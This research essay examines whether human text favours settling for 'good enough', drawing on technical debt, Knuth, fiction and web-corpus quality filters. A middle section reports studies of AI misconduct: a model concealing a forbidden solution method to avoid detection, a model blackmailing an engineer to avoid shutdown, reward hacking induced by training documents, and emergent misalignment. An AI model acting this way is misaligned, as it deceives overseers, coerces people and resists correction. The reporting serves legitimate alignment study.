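Other professional writing records satisficing openly. Programmers sometimes admit to a shortcut in code comments, which the computer ignores, with notes such as "temporary hack" or "TODO: handle empty files". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, quote a definition of technical debt as "code being not quite right yet".

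Potdar and Shihab (2014), in *An Exploratory Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, looked for comments admitting shortcuts in four large open-source projects (Eclipse, Chromium OS, Apache HTTP Server and ArgoUML). They read more than 101,000 comments by hand, according to Farias, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Use of a Contextualized Vocabulary*. Between 2.4 and 31 percent of files contained an admitted shortcut. More experienced developers introduced most of these shortcuts, which suggests that they were mostly deliberate decisions and not beginners' mistakes. Experienced developers may also be more willing to admit them, however.

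Developers meant to come back to these shortcuts, but only 26.3 to 63.5 percent of them ever disappeared from the code. Even that may overstate the repairs, because a comment also disappears when somebody deletes the whole file. The comments are good evidence of satisficing, but a reader who took them literally would get the aspiration level wrong, because "TODO" implies that the code isn't good enough yet, and in many cases the developers behaved as if it was.

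Deadlines are an obvious reason to settle. *Examining the impact of self admitted technical debt on software quality* lists tight schedules, a partner's release date and pressure to reach the market among the reasons practitioners take on technical debt. Potdar and Shihab, however, found no correlation between time pressure and the amount of admitted debt. Both could be true if developers in a hurry take more shortcuts but don't write comments about them. Some of the record may also be outside the code. Half of the developers surveyed by Cassee and Di Penta said it would be better to discuss such debt in issue trackers, where teams list work to be done.

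Engineering drawings state an aspiration level explicitly. If a drawing specifies a shaft 20 millimeters wide, plus or minus 0.05, every shaft between 19.95 and 20.05 passes, and the inspector has no reason to look for the one closest to 20. The engineer may have set that tolerance by calculating the cheapest one that would work, much as a flat hunter who maximizes under search costs can end up with a threshold. The drawing still gives everyone who uses it a rule to accept whatever is good enough.

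Scientific papers have a weaker equivalent in their stated limitations. Franco and colleagues concede that the studies they examined are not a random sample of social science and report leaving out 21 whose results or fate they couldn't establish. Readers can learn from such a passage where the authors stopped, but rarely whether they stopped because the evidence was good enough or because money ran out, or whether they wrote the passage because a reviewer asked for it.

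### High standards and stopping points

Editing makes people look more demanding than they usually are, but edited text can still record satisficing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each draft of a paragraph is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 for quality. A writer who accepts the first draft above 70 needs 3.3 drafts on average, and the accepted paragraphs average 85. A writer who accepts the first draft above 95 needs 20 drafts on average, and the accepted paragraphs average 97.5. Both writers are satisficing, because each stops at a draft that is good enough for them. A writer for whom no draft is ever good enough publishes nothing, so that writer's work doesn't appear in published text.

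Someone who reads only the accepted paragraphs will overestimate how well people write at the first attempt, and perhaps how carefully they choose in general. Editing may be one reason that language models overestimate human rationality, and developers' later quality filters may add to the effect. But publication also screens out writers who can't stop revising, so in this respect the published record contains too few maximizers.

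Knuth had a very high aspiration level and a definite stopping point. In *The future of TEX and METAFONT* (1990) he announced that his work on TeX and its companion programs had ended and that he would correct only extremely serious bugs. He granted that any complex system can be improved and did not claim to have found the best solution to every problem, but he thought an unchanging system was worth more to its users than further improvements. TeX was then at version 3.1, and he decided that any corrected versions would be numbered 3.14, 3.141 and so on, approaching pi. At his death the version number is to become exactly pi, and any remaining bugs will be permanent "features".

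Knuth has kept to a similar rule in small matters. A list of reports from TUG, the TeX users' group, includes a complaint that the spacing after capitals, as in "OK,", is slightly wrong in dozens of places in his books and programs. He answered that he corrects such spacing only when he notices something amiss in proofreading. A stated threshold can also affect what other people write down. Hu (2021, *typo A332*) found a misprint in one of the books but didn't report it at first, because Knuth had said he would make changes only for "a real technical mistake".

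It is hard to tell from one finished project how much a person wants overall. Knuth stopped work on TeX, but he was also writing *The Art of Computer Programming*, which he hoped to extend to a seventh volume. Published work is therefore fair evidence that people stop searching at some point, but poor evidence that their goals are limited.

Maximizing does not always go on forever, either. TeX itself maximizes when it picks the line breaks with the fewest demerits, but a paragraph has a limited number of possible breaks, and the program then moves on to the next paragraph. The maximizers that people fear can always raise their measure by doing more.

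### Predicting work that took years

Finished text is hard to predict because a text predictor has to anticipate in moments what an author may have taken years to find. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) used this point to argue against the common belief that GPTs, OpenAI's family of language models, can't become more intelligent than the humans whose writing they are trained on.

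His argument starts with cases in which prediction is harder than writing. Anyone can choose the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A predictor that has seen only "8,633 =" must find the factors, and no known method is practical when the primes are large enough. Science papers and news reports are hard to predict for a similar reason, because their authors learned what happened by running the experiment or waiting for the event. Authors also spend hours or days on some passages, while the model has only a fixed number of computing steps per token.

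Even mistakes can be hard to predict. A person makes an error without trying, but predicting it requires working out which error that person will make. Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts text to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concludes that the task can require more than human intelligence. He adds that, because the task is different from being human and harder, it would be surprising if such models thought as humans do.

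Suppose a paper describes a test of eight compounds and then names the one that worked. A predictor with no information about chemistry gives each compound a probability of one in eight and incurs a training penalty of about 2.1. A predictor that can work out the answer incurs almost no penalty. Training therefore rewards skill at chemistry even beyond that of the paper's authors, who could run the test instead of predicting its result.

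In the discussion published with *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reviewer accused Yudkowsky of defending a modest claim, that the models' training task is prediction, while advertising a bolder one about what the models are. The reviewer also pointed out that intelligence beyond the human level would help with being human too, because a more intelligent person does better at whatever that involves. Another objection was that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of what a system of limited size will learn. A defender answered that Yudkowsky needed only to show that improvements beyond human level would still reduce the penalty.

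The defender is right about that, and the argument shows that the belief in a human ceiling is wrong, though it doesn't show how far a particular model will get. Blake doubts that text carries enough information for a model to reconstruct the thoughts behind it. This objection is strongest for edited text, since nobody could recover Knuth's two discarded formulas from the third. But a predictor is trained to produce the third formula, and it may not need the history to do that.

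The missing history could still matter because polished text contains few examples of someone noticing a mistake and recovering from it. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between dxu and habryka, habryka argues that human writers have learned from long feedback to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray, whereas a model may go wrong at the same point every time. Habryka still expects models to become vastly superhuman in some respects, such as the number of facts they remember. The reviewer who criticized Yudkowsky's claims also said that the question had lost its practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer relied on human text alone.

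None of this implies that a better predictor would be less inclined to settle for good enough. An ideal predictor of Knuth would anticipate both his improved formula in 1982 and his decision to stop in 1990. Greater skill would make it more accurate about when people settle. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that human brains are also trained to predict, in their case the next sensory input, so a training task alone doesn't tell us what kind of thing the trained system is. That weakens Yudkowsky's inference that a system trained on a different task will think differently. It doesn't establish the optimistic argument, though, because a model could predict satisficing perfectly without satisficing itself.

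Unlimited goals could still enter through the way people use the predictor, among other ways. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. If its users always chose the action whose predicted footage showed the most happy people, they could end up with a world in which people only looked happy on camera. The maximizing here comes from the users' rule for choosing actions, and the same model could serve other purposes without that rule.

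The other route is through the people and characters in the text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that a model can still show power-seeking behavior if it is trained to predict agents who seek power. Such agents may be common in a badly written thriller but are absent from a carefully edited washing machine manual.

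## Ruthless characters in fiction and how text judges them

Novelists and screenwriters can invent behavior as well as select it. If a plot needs a character who wants one thing badly from start to finish, the writer makes one up. Fiction therefore adds to the written record a great deal of single-minded striving that nobody ever did, and it usually gives some indication of how to judge it.

### Why plots favor people who don't settle

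Most plots need a character who wants something and an obstacle in the way. A character who takes the first acceptable option gets around the obstacle and ends the story. In a typical detective novel, a police inspector satisfices by arresting the first plausible suspect in an early chapter. The inspector is nearly always wrong, because a correct arrest would end the story too early. The detective who keeps looking turns out to be right. Novels like this record satisficing but present it as a mistake.

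Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* has a more sympathetic example. Charlotte Lucas accepts the pompous clergyman Mr Collins days after her friend Elizabeth Bennet has turned him down. "I ask only a comfortable home," she explains, which is a clear statement of an aspiration level. Elizabeth is dismayed. She later refuses a much richer man and marries him only after she has come to love him. A reader can learn from the novel that people satisfice and how they explain it, but also that the heroine thinks less of them for it.

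A ruthless character can have a limited goal. Captain Ahab in *Moby-Dick* wants to kill one particular whale, but he sacrifices his ship and nearly all his crew to do it. In the Grimms' tale of the fisherman and his wife, a magic fish grants the wife a cottage, then a castle, then makes her king, emperor and pope. When she asks to be like God, the fish sends the couple back to their hovel. Her husband had thought the cottage was enough. She is a satisficer, but her aspiration level rises each time the fish grants a wish, much as Simon would have predicted. An observer would therefore see no difference between her and someone with unlimited goals.

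Both stories show what happens to people who won't stop. A text predictor has to predict the endings as well as the ambition, so it learns that such people tend to end badly, perhaps more reliably than they do in life. Fictional detectives, for example, catch nearly every murderer, unlike real police. But some genres are more sympathetic to ruthless characters. Heist films invite the audience to hope that the thieves escape, and a revenge story may let its hero ruin several people before any character urges restraint.

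### Heroes and villains in Victorian novels

*Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) gives some idea of how novelists distribute motives among their characters. It reports a survey in which 519 scholars and students of nineteenth-century British literature rated 435 characters from 143 canonical novels. The online questionnaire covered each character's goals, success in achieving them, choice of partners and personality. Personality was rated on the five traits standard in modern psychology, including agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative.

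An earlier paper from the same project, *Hierarchy in the Library* (2008), compared protagonists with antagonists. Antagonists were much more strongly driven by social dominance, meaning the pursuit of wealth, power and prestige, while protagonists were more cooperative. The four researchers had predicted this from a theory about hunter-gatherers, who keep would-be bosses in check by ridiculing and shunning them. In their view, readers learn from novels to dislike people who want to dominate, which also helps keep such people in check.

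The raters already knew who the villains were, which may have affected their answers. Someone who remembers a character as the villain will probably also remember them as power-hungry. The sample consists of novels that critics admired enough to keep teaching, and motives might be distributed differently in a pulp thriller from the same decade. The ratings also don't measure whether characters settle for good enough, since a character who wants a fortune can still marry the first acceptable heiress.

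Still, the survey is useful evidence about the other two kinds of moderation. Canonical fiction contains many characters who want a great deal and treat others badly to get it, but readers are mostly meant to dislike them. In the 2011 paper, Johnson and colleagues conclude that Victorian novels largely match what psychologists now know about personality, except that the novelists exaggerate the importance of agreeableness. If that holds for other fiction, a predictor would learn that a character who craves power is probably the villain. Whether this makes an AI assistant safer depends on which character the assistant most resembles.

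Language models also learn some novels better than others. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 short passages from 571 works of fiction and asked them to fill in a blanked-out name. The models did best on out-of-copyright classics and popular science fiction and fantasy, and they tended to do better on books whose passages appeared often on the web. Those models are now several generations old, but people still quote and discuss their favorite books online. Developers' filters determine how much fiction a corpus contains, but the stories that appear in it hundreds of times are the ones readers are most enthusiastic about. Dark lords and murderous computers are especially common in science fiction and fantasy, although fans who quote a dark lord also spend a lot of time arguing about how wicked he was.

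### Is written morality stricter than conduct?

People also pass judgment in sermons, advice columns, codes of conduct and court rulings. Most of them have time to think and are not facing the temptation themselves. Someone who writes to a newspaper that everyone should hand back extra change may well keep it at the supermarket. Written morality is therefore plausibly stricter than everyday conduct. If so, a model trained on text that underrepresents settling for good enough might also learn an exaggerated sense of what is forbidden.

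Some optimists suggest that such a model could even behave better than an ordinary person. People who write about ethics have time to reason, and reasoning has sometimes led them well beyond their instincts, for example to the idea that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbor's. But writers have been strict mainly about the wrongs they noticed. People wrote defenses of slavery for centuries, and many more lived beside it and wrote about other things.

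This case rests more on argument than on measurement. The amplified agreeableness that Johnson and colleagues found partly supports it, but only for one country's most respected novels. Cosmos Institute argues that models absorb norms along with language. It describes a range from thin norms, such as the difference between a threat and a request, to thick ones, such as a full view of what is fair or harmful. If no sharp line separates the thin norms from the thick ones, a model that learns what a threat is may also learn something about fairness.

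However, a model can know a norm without following it, and some models have done so. Cosmos Institute cites a case from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos. On rare occasions, the model reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. It could hardly have tried to hide the violation this way without some grasp of the rule it had broken.

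*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes another case, from an Anthropic test in which a model that handles a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. One model noted that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical gray area and decided to do it anyway, because its main directive was to serve American interests. The model could name blackmail only because it had learned what blackmail is, but that knowledge did not stop it from choosing to blackmail Kyle.

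Text may even supply a motive for ruthless behavior. Human writing contains many desperate people who know they are doing wrong. Cosmos Institute cites research in which Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, and traced them largely to pretraining. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model blackmailed people more often in a test.

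### Changing what models read about AI

Researchers can test the influence of text more directly by adding or removing training documents and measuring how the model's behavior changes. Most of these experiments use documents about AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence of the effect of text about Ahab, or about real generals and tycoons.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested whether models cheat more after reading that models cheat. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the test that grades a program. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One set, of about 150 million tokens, described a Claude that always hacks when it gets the chance, and the other, of about 92 million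 tokens, described a Claude that never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking but gave no examples of it.

Hu and colleagues then trained several base models on one set or the other. They did not give the models' sizes, identifying them only by labels from S to XL, plus a separate model called Haiku. The XL model's rate of reward hacking was 4.7 percent before this training, 9.1 percent after the first set, and 3.5 percent after the second. Haiku's rates were 4.1, 7.2, and 2.9 percent. But the L model did not hack more after training on text about a Claude that hacks, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.

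Some of the documents about the honest Claude explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. After training on the whole set, the XL model hacked less, but the share of its answers that reasoned about earning reward rose from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. So text can strengthen rule-keeping and encourage thoughts of maximizing at the same time, as one would expect if selection affects each kind of moderation differently.

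Realistic post-training removed most of the damage. The rate of attempts to overwrite the grading test fell from at most 0.09 percent to zero or within error of it. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on examples of helpful answers until they showed hardly any sign of seeking reward, then rewarded them for tasks they could pass by hacking. All the models hacked more, but those previously trained on text about Claude hacking reasoned about reward far more than the others. An influence that post-training seems to have erased can apparently return when rewards favor it.

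In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch, which is a better test of a corpus's effect. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. For one model, a filter removed documents about AI and unfavorable portrayals of intelligent nonhumans, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the web text. Other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly when the stakes are high. The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

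Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can either pass on the goals its developers specified or secretly pass on its own. The bad choice always had some appeal for an AI with its own goals, such as letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. Tice and colleagues created synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect carried over to those. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The last two columns are for models that had been post-trained and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

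| Training text | Base, covered scenarios | Base, new scenarios | Post-trained, covered | Post-trained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their good documents often show an AI considering the bad action and then rejecting it, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI has no examples of how to handle such a choice. This suggests that moral commentary may offset the influence of the villains it comments on.

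Oddly, the model given documents about bad AIs throughout training behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress later. When such documents were instead added at the end, in an extra billion tokens that were half synthetic, the model still behaved worse than the unfiltered one. The amount of ruthless text in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to a model's behavior unless we also know when in training it appeared.

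These models are small by current standards, and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each. Choosing between two written options is also very different from running a business or a computer network. The models' post-training did not include rewards for solving tasks with checkable answers, the kind of training most likely to favor maximizing. Because the filter targeted machines, it left Macbeth and other human schemers in every model's training text, so the experiment can't show how those schemers affect the models.

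In the same study, Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories improved the models' choices far less than direct descriptions written around high-stakes scenarios. One explanation is that most of the text in fiction is scenery and plot. Another is that a small model may not generalize from a character's loyalty in a story to a decision about its own shutdown.

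Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with stories. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. This significantly reduced misconduct in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, although the stories weren't about any of those things. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The models and tests differ too much from those of Tice and colleagues to tell why only one set of stories worked, but Anthropic's stories narrated the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions.

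When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation, misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. The examples were chat transcripts, not novels, but the results suggest that a model learns more from a decent act if the text also explains why it was decent. Ordinary writing often omits that explanation, since people who wait their turn in a queue rarely say why.

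The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training with rewards. But that training was aimed at harmless behavior, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in an environment that encourages it. They also found a gap between knowing Claude's beliefs and adopting them, because even after this training, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

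### Villains and helpers who are human

Two studies from 2026 come closer to human characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines a known problem: a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, may start to behave badly in general. In four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, this training produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time. Vetter and colleagues then looked for features, or patterns of internal activity, that had become stronger. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Most of the features that had this effect involved pursuing power and treating ethical limits as obstacles.

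To find out where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that activated them most. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those human-written documents did not reliably turn the models bad, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

Most likely, villain stories help teach a model what a villain is, but reading more of them doesn't turn an assistant into one. The format or the machine-written phrasing must also matter. The web documents were a stand-in for the models' original training data, which the developers have not disclosed, and brief training at the end may not have the same effect as reading villain stories throughout. Format can also work the other way. Kutasov and colleagues taught the constitution more effectively through documents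 than through chat, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that documents are especially effective for lasting alignment.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly distinguishes playing a part from adopting it. Training a model to speak as a character can make it perform the part fluently while changing surprisingly little of what it internally treats as true. Training on narrow bad examples, as Vetter and colleagues did, changes what the model treats as true far more broadly.

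The most direct test involving human characters is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none featuring an AI, in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In some stories, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. When only 100 of the 6,000 stories went this way, the trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of its conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 percent of the time.

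The assistant also picked up attitudes that nobody in a story stated. In another 4,000 stories, the adviser always helped with spreadsheets politely and correctly, but the narrator hinted at reluctance through details such as fingers pausing on the keyboard. After training on these stories, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet work when offered something else. Similar hints in novels might pass on to a model how much characters want, or how readily they settle, even if the novels never discuss either.

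The assistant adopts some characters' habits much more than others'. In one experiment, when told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit, but when the researchers instructed the model to be unhelpful and dismissive, it leaned toward the dismissive characters' habits instead. Even small resemblances had an effect, as the assistant learned more from characters with ties to universities such as Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

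If this holds for real fiction, a sneering tyrant should influence an assistant less than a kind, well-educated doctor who bends one rule for a patient. Heroes would then be a greater worry than previously thought, and villains a smaller one, since readers forgive heroes a good deal. But these experiments differ greatly from training on a real corpus. Language models wrote the stories, which had hardly any plot, and the model was already an assistant when it was trained on them.

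*Story Imprinting* didn't vary how long its characters search before they choose, but its method would suit that question well. Researchers could write one set of stories in which helpful people take the first decent flat and another in which they insist on seeing all ten, then train an assistant on each set and compare how long the two keep looking.

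## How training corpora are filtered

Web pages make up most of a typical training corpus, and developers discard nearly all the pages they start with. Open projects usually get these pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, turned 104 of these snapshots into training text for its Olmo 3 models. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents and used about 3.2 billion, or one in 80.

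Much of the text that filters remove is spam, foreign-language text or duplicate pages, and removing it loses little evidence about human behavior. But some filters also select by style and subject, which could change how much of the remaining text describes ordinary choices.

### From a crawl to clean text

A web page arrives as code, so developers first extract the readable text and drop menus and other clutter. They then filter the pages with simple rules. The Allen Institute, for example, removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that weren't in English. These rules removed about 85 percent of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

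Such rules check only surface features of a text, but they can still remove some kinds of writing more often than others. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text. One FineWeb rule drops any page on which at least 67 percent of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. An online diary made up of lines like "Soup. Walked. Bed at ten." would fail that test, even though it is a very direct record of ordinary days.

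The next step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies made up 67 percent of the Allen Institute's remaining documents. Removing these and near-copies left 9.8 billion documents. The institute then cut repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words). A press release that appears on a thousand websites therefore counts about once, but a famous line from a novel is short enough to stay in the corpus each time someone quotes it.

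Removing every duplicate can make a corpus worse. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots, starting with the newest, which eliminated up to 90 percent of the data in the oldest snapshots. In a 2013 snapshot they examined, the 10 percent they had kept was worse than the 90 percent they had removed, with more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. They then switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

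The Allen Institute removed duplicates more aggressively but later put some repetition back. It sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then repeated the best pages up to seven times. In its example, it drops the bottom 40 percent of pages and includes the top 5 percent seven times each. How often a page appears in the training data then depends mainly on its topic and quality score, and much less on how many websites copied it.

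### How a quality filter scores a page

Two quality filters are especially common in open corpora. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from the web. Its developers relied on datasets produced with these two filters.

The first is FineWeb-Edu, by Penedo and colleagues. They used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding up points for separate criteria. Their prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that highly technical pages wouldn't get all the top scores. They then trained a much smaller program to reproduce the ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 9 percent of the text.

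Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built the second filter, DCLM-fasttext, by training a simple classifier on two sets of text. The first contained instructions with answers, along with popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The second contained random web pages. The classifier learned which words and pairs of adjacent words distinguish the two sets. It scores each new page by how closely the page resembles the first set, and Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10 percent.

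Most of the examples of good text were conversations with GPT-4, so this filter selects human writing partly by how much it sounds like a chatbot's answer. The Allen Institute filtered data for Olmo 3 in a similar way and added two more collections of chatbot conversations to the examples of good text. Li and colleagues had also tried using Wikipedia for the examples, but the resulting language model was clearly worse.

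### What the two filters keep

Until recently, developers knew little about what kinds of writing such filters remove. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 formats and 24 topics, then applied both filters to it. They had already cleaned and deduplicated the corpus, so "unfiltered" in the table means only that no quality filter had been applied. Each page has one format and one topic, and the figures are percentages of tokens.

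| | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Format** | | | |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Professional nonfiction (essays, memoirs, long reads) | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge article (such as Wikipedia) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial (including recipes) | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
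| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Legal notice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Topic** | | | |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

FineWeb-Edu lowers the share of informal writing (blogs, comments and user reviews) from 33 percent of the corpus to 21 percent, while DCLM-fasttext raises it to 40 percent. Both filters raise the share of academic writing, knowledge articles and professional nonfiction, from 13 percent to 39 percent with FineWeb-Edu and to 23 percent with DCLM-fasttext. Both therefore give more weight to the kinds of text in which editing has hidden the writer's search, but FineWeb-Edu has a much stronger effect.

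These are shares of the filtered text, for which Wettig and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15 percent of the corpus. From this we estimate that FineWeb-Edu kept about 54 percent of academic writing, 11 percent of blogs and 2 percent of user reviews. DCLM-fasttext kept about 43 percent of creative writing and 17 percent of blogs, so it discarded most blogs even though it raised their share of the text.

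Creative writing (stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics) is a small part of the web text in every case. DCLM-fasttext nearly triples its share, perhaps because people often ask chatbots for stories. Pages that discuss fiction mostly count as blogs, comments or reviews.

For the argument about moderation, the most worrying change is the drop in writing about daily life. Social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, falls by almost three quarters with FineWeb-Edu, and home and hobbies falls by about half or more with either filter. People already leave most ordinary choices out of their writing, and some of the choices they do record should appear under these topics. User reviews also nearly disappear with FineWeb-Edu, but this matters less because reviews are weak evidence of how people choose.

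The filters also remove a lot of immoderate text. Most product pages are written to make people want something, and their share falls by more than half with either filter. Sports writing, which features many people who never stop trying to win, also becomes less common. The effect on text about rules is mixed. Terms of service and other legal notices nearly disappear, but writing about religion, much of which tells people how to behave, becomes more common.

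A text's format and topic don't determine the behavior it describes. A blog post can describe months of marathon training or a lazy Sunday on the sofa. If a filter kept all the posts about training and dropped all the posts about lazy Sundays, the share of blogs in the corpus might not change.

Wettig and colleagues found some evidence that selection within categories matters. They trained models on randomly chosen pages, but in the same mix of topics and formats that each filter had produced. This reproduced 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on their tests but only 35 percent of DCLM-fasttext's. Much of DCLM-fasttext's effect therefore seems to come from which blogs or comments it keeps, which the table cannot show. A post explaining how to choose a washing machine may well score higher than one that mentions buying the first machine that fitted, because it sounds more like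 a chatbot's answer. This is a guess, because none of these studies looked at how people in the texts make choices.

The labels are approximate. A large language model labeled a sample of pages, and smaller classifiers learned to reproduce its labels. When the large model was confident, the classifiers matched about 92 percent of its format labels and 94 percent of its topic labels, but it was confident about the format of only 79 percent of pages. Some pages also fit more than one format. A blog post that includes a recipe in a story about a family weekend is both a tutorial and a personal blog, but it can have only one format label.

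### Quality depends on the test

Developers judge a filter mainly by how well a model trained on its output does on standard tests, so the choice of tests affects how much everyday writing survives. Wettig and colleagues showed this with two popular tests: MMLU, which asks exam questions from many academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking which continuation of a short passage is plausible. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of topics, then estimated the best mixture for each test.

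The estimated best mixture for MMLU was 26.3 percent science and technology, 1.1 percent home and hobbies and 0.1 percent social life. The estimate for HellaSwag was 2.3 percent science and technology, 16.5 percent home and hobbies and 6.1 percent social life. In a separate estimate for formats, personal blogs made up 31.5 percent of the HellaSwag mixture, well above their share of the unfiltered corpus. These estimates come from very small models and are sensitive to noise, but the difference between the two benchmarks is large.

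Filtering involves a similar trade-off. Selecting training text with FineWeb-Edu raised a model's score on MMLU, an exam-style test, from 30.3 to 34.3 percent, but lowered its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 57.5 to 56.0 percent. When Wettig and colleagues kept the filter but adjusted the mix of topics and formats to suit both tests, the HellaSwag score rose to 62.5 percent and the MMLU score hardly changed. Developers can therefore keep more writing about daily life with little effect on exam scores, and they have a reason to if they test for common sense. No standard test in these studies measures how well a model predicts when people stop searching.

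### Whose pages the filters drop

Filters also change whose lives the corpus describes. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. They took another page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters used for earlier language models, six for quality and four for identifying English text.

Nearly all the filters removed organizations' pages more often than individuals', even among sites on the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can pay for editing. A set of rules from Gopher, a 2021 language model, removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. This result slightly favors the optimistic argument, because company websites contain little about how people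 make decisions such as choosing a flat.

But the filters removed individuals' pages at very different rates depending on their roles. One filter scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia. When Lucy and colleagues removed the 10 percent of pages with the lowest scores, they lost about 20 percent of the pages by people who called themselves "momma", 19 percent of those by people who called themselves "mama", and 20 percent of those by dental assistants. The 10 percent with the highest scores included 33 percent of sopranos' pages and 32 percent of conductors'. Across the filters that scored quality with a trained model, pages by people in less prestigious occupations got slightly lower scores.

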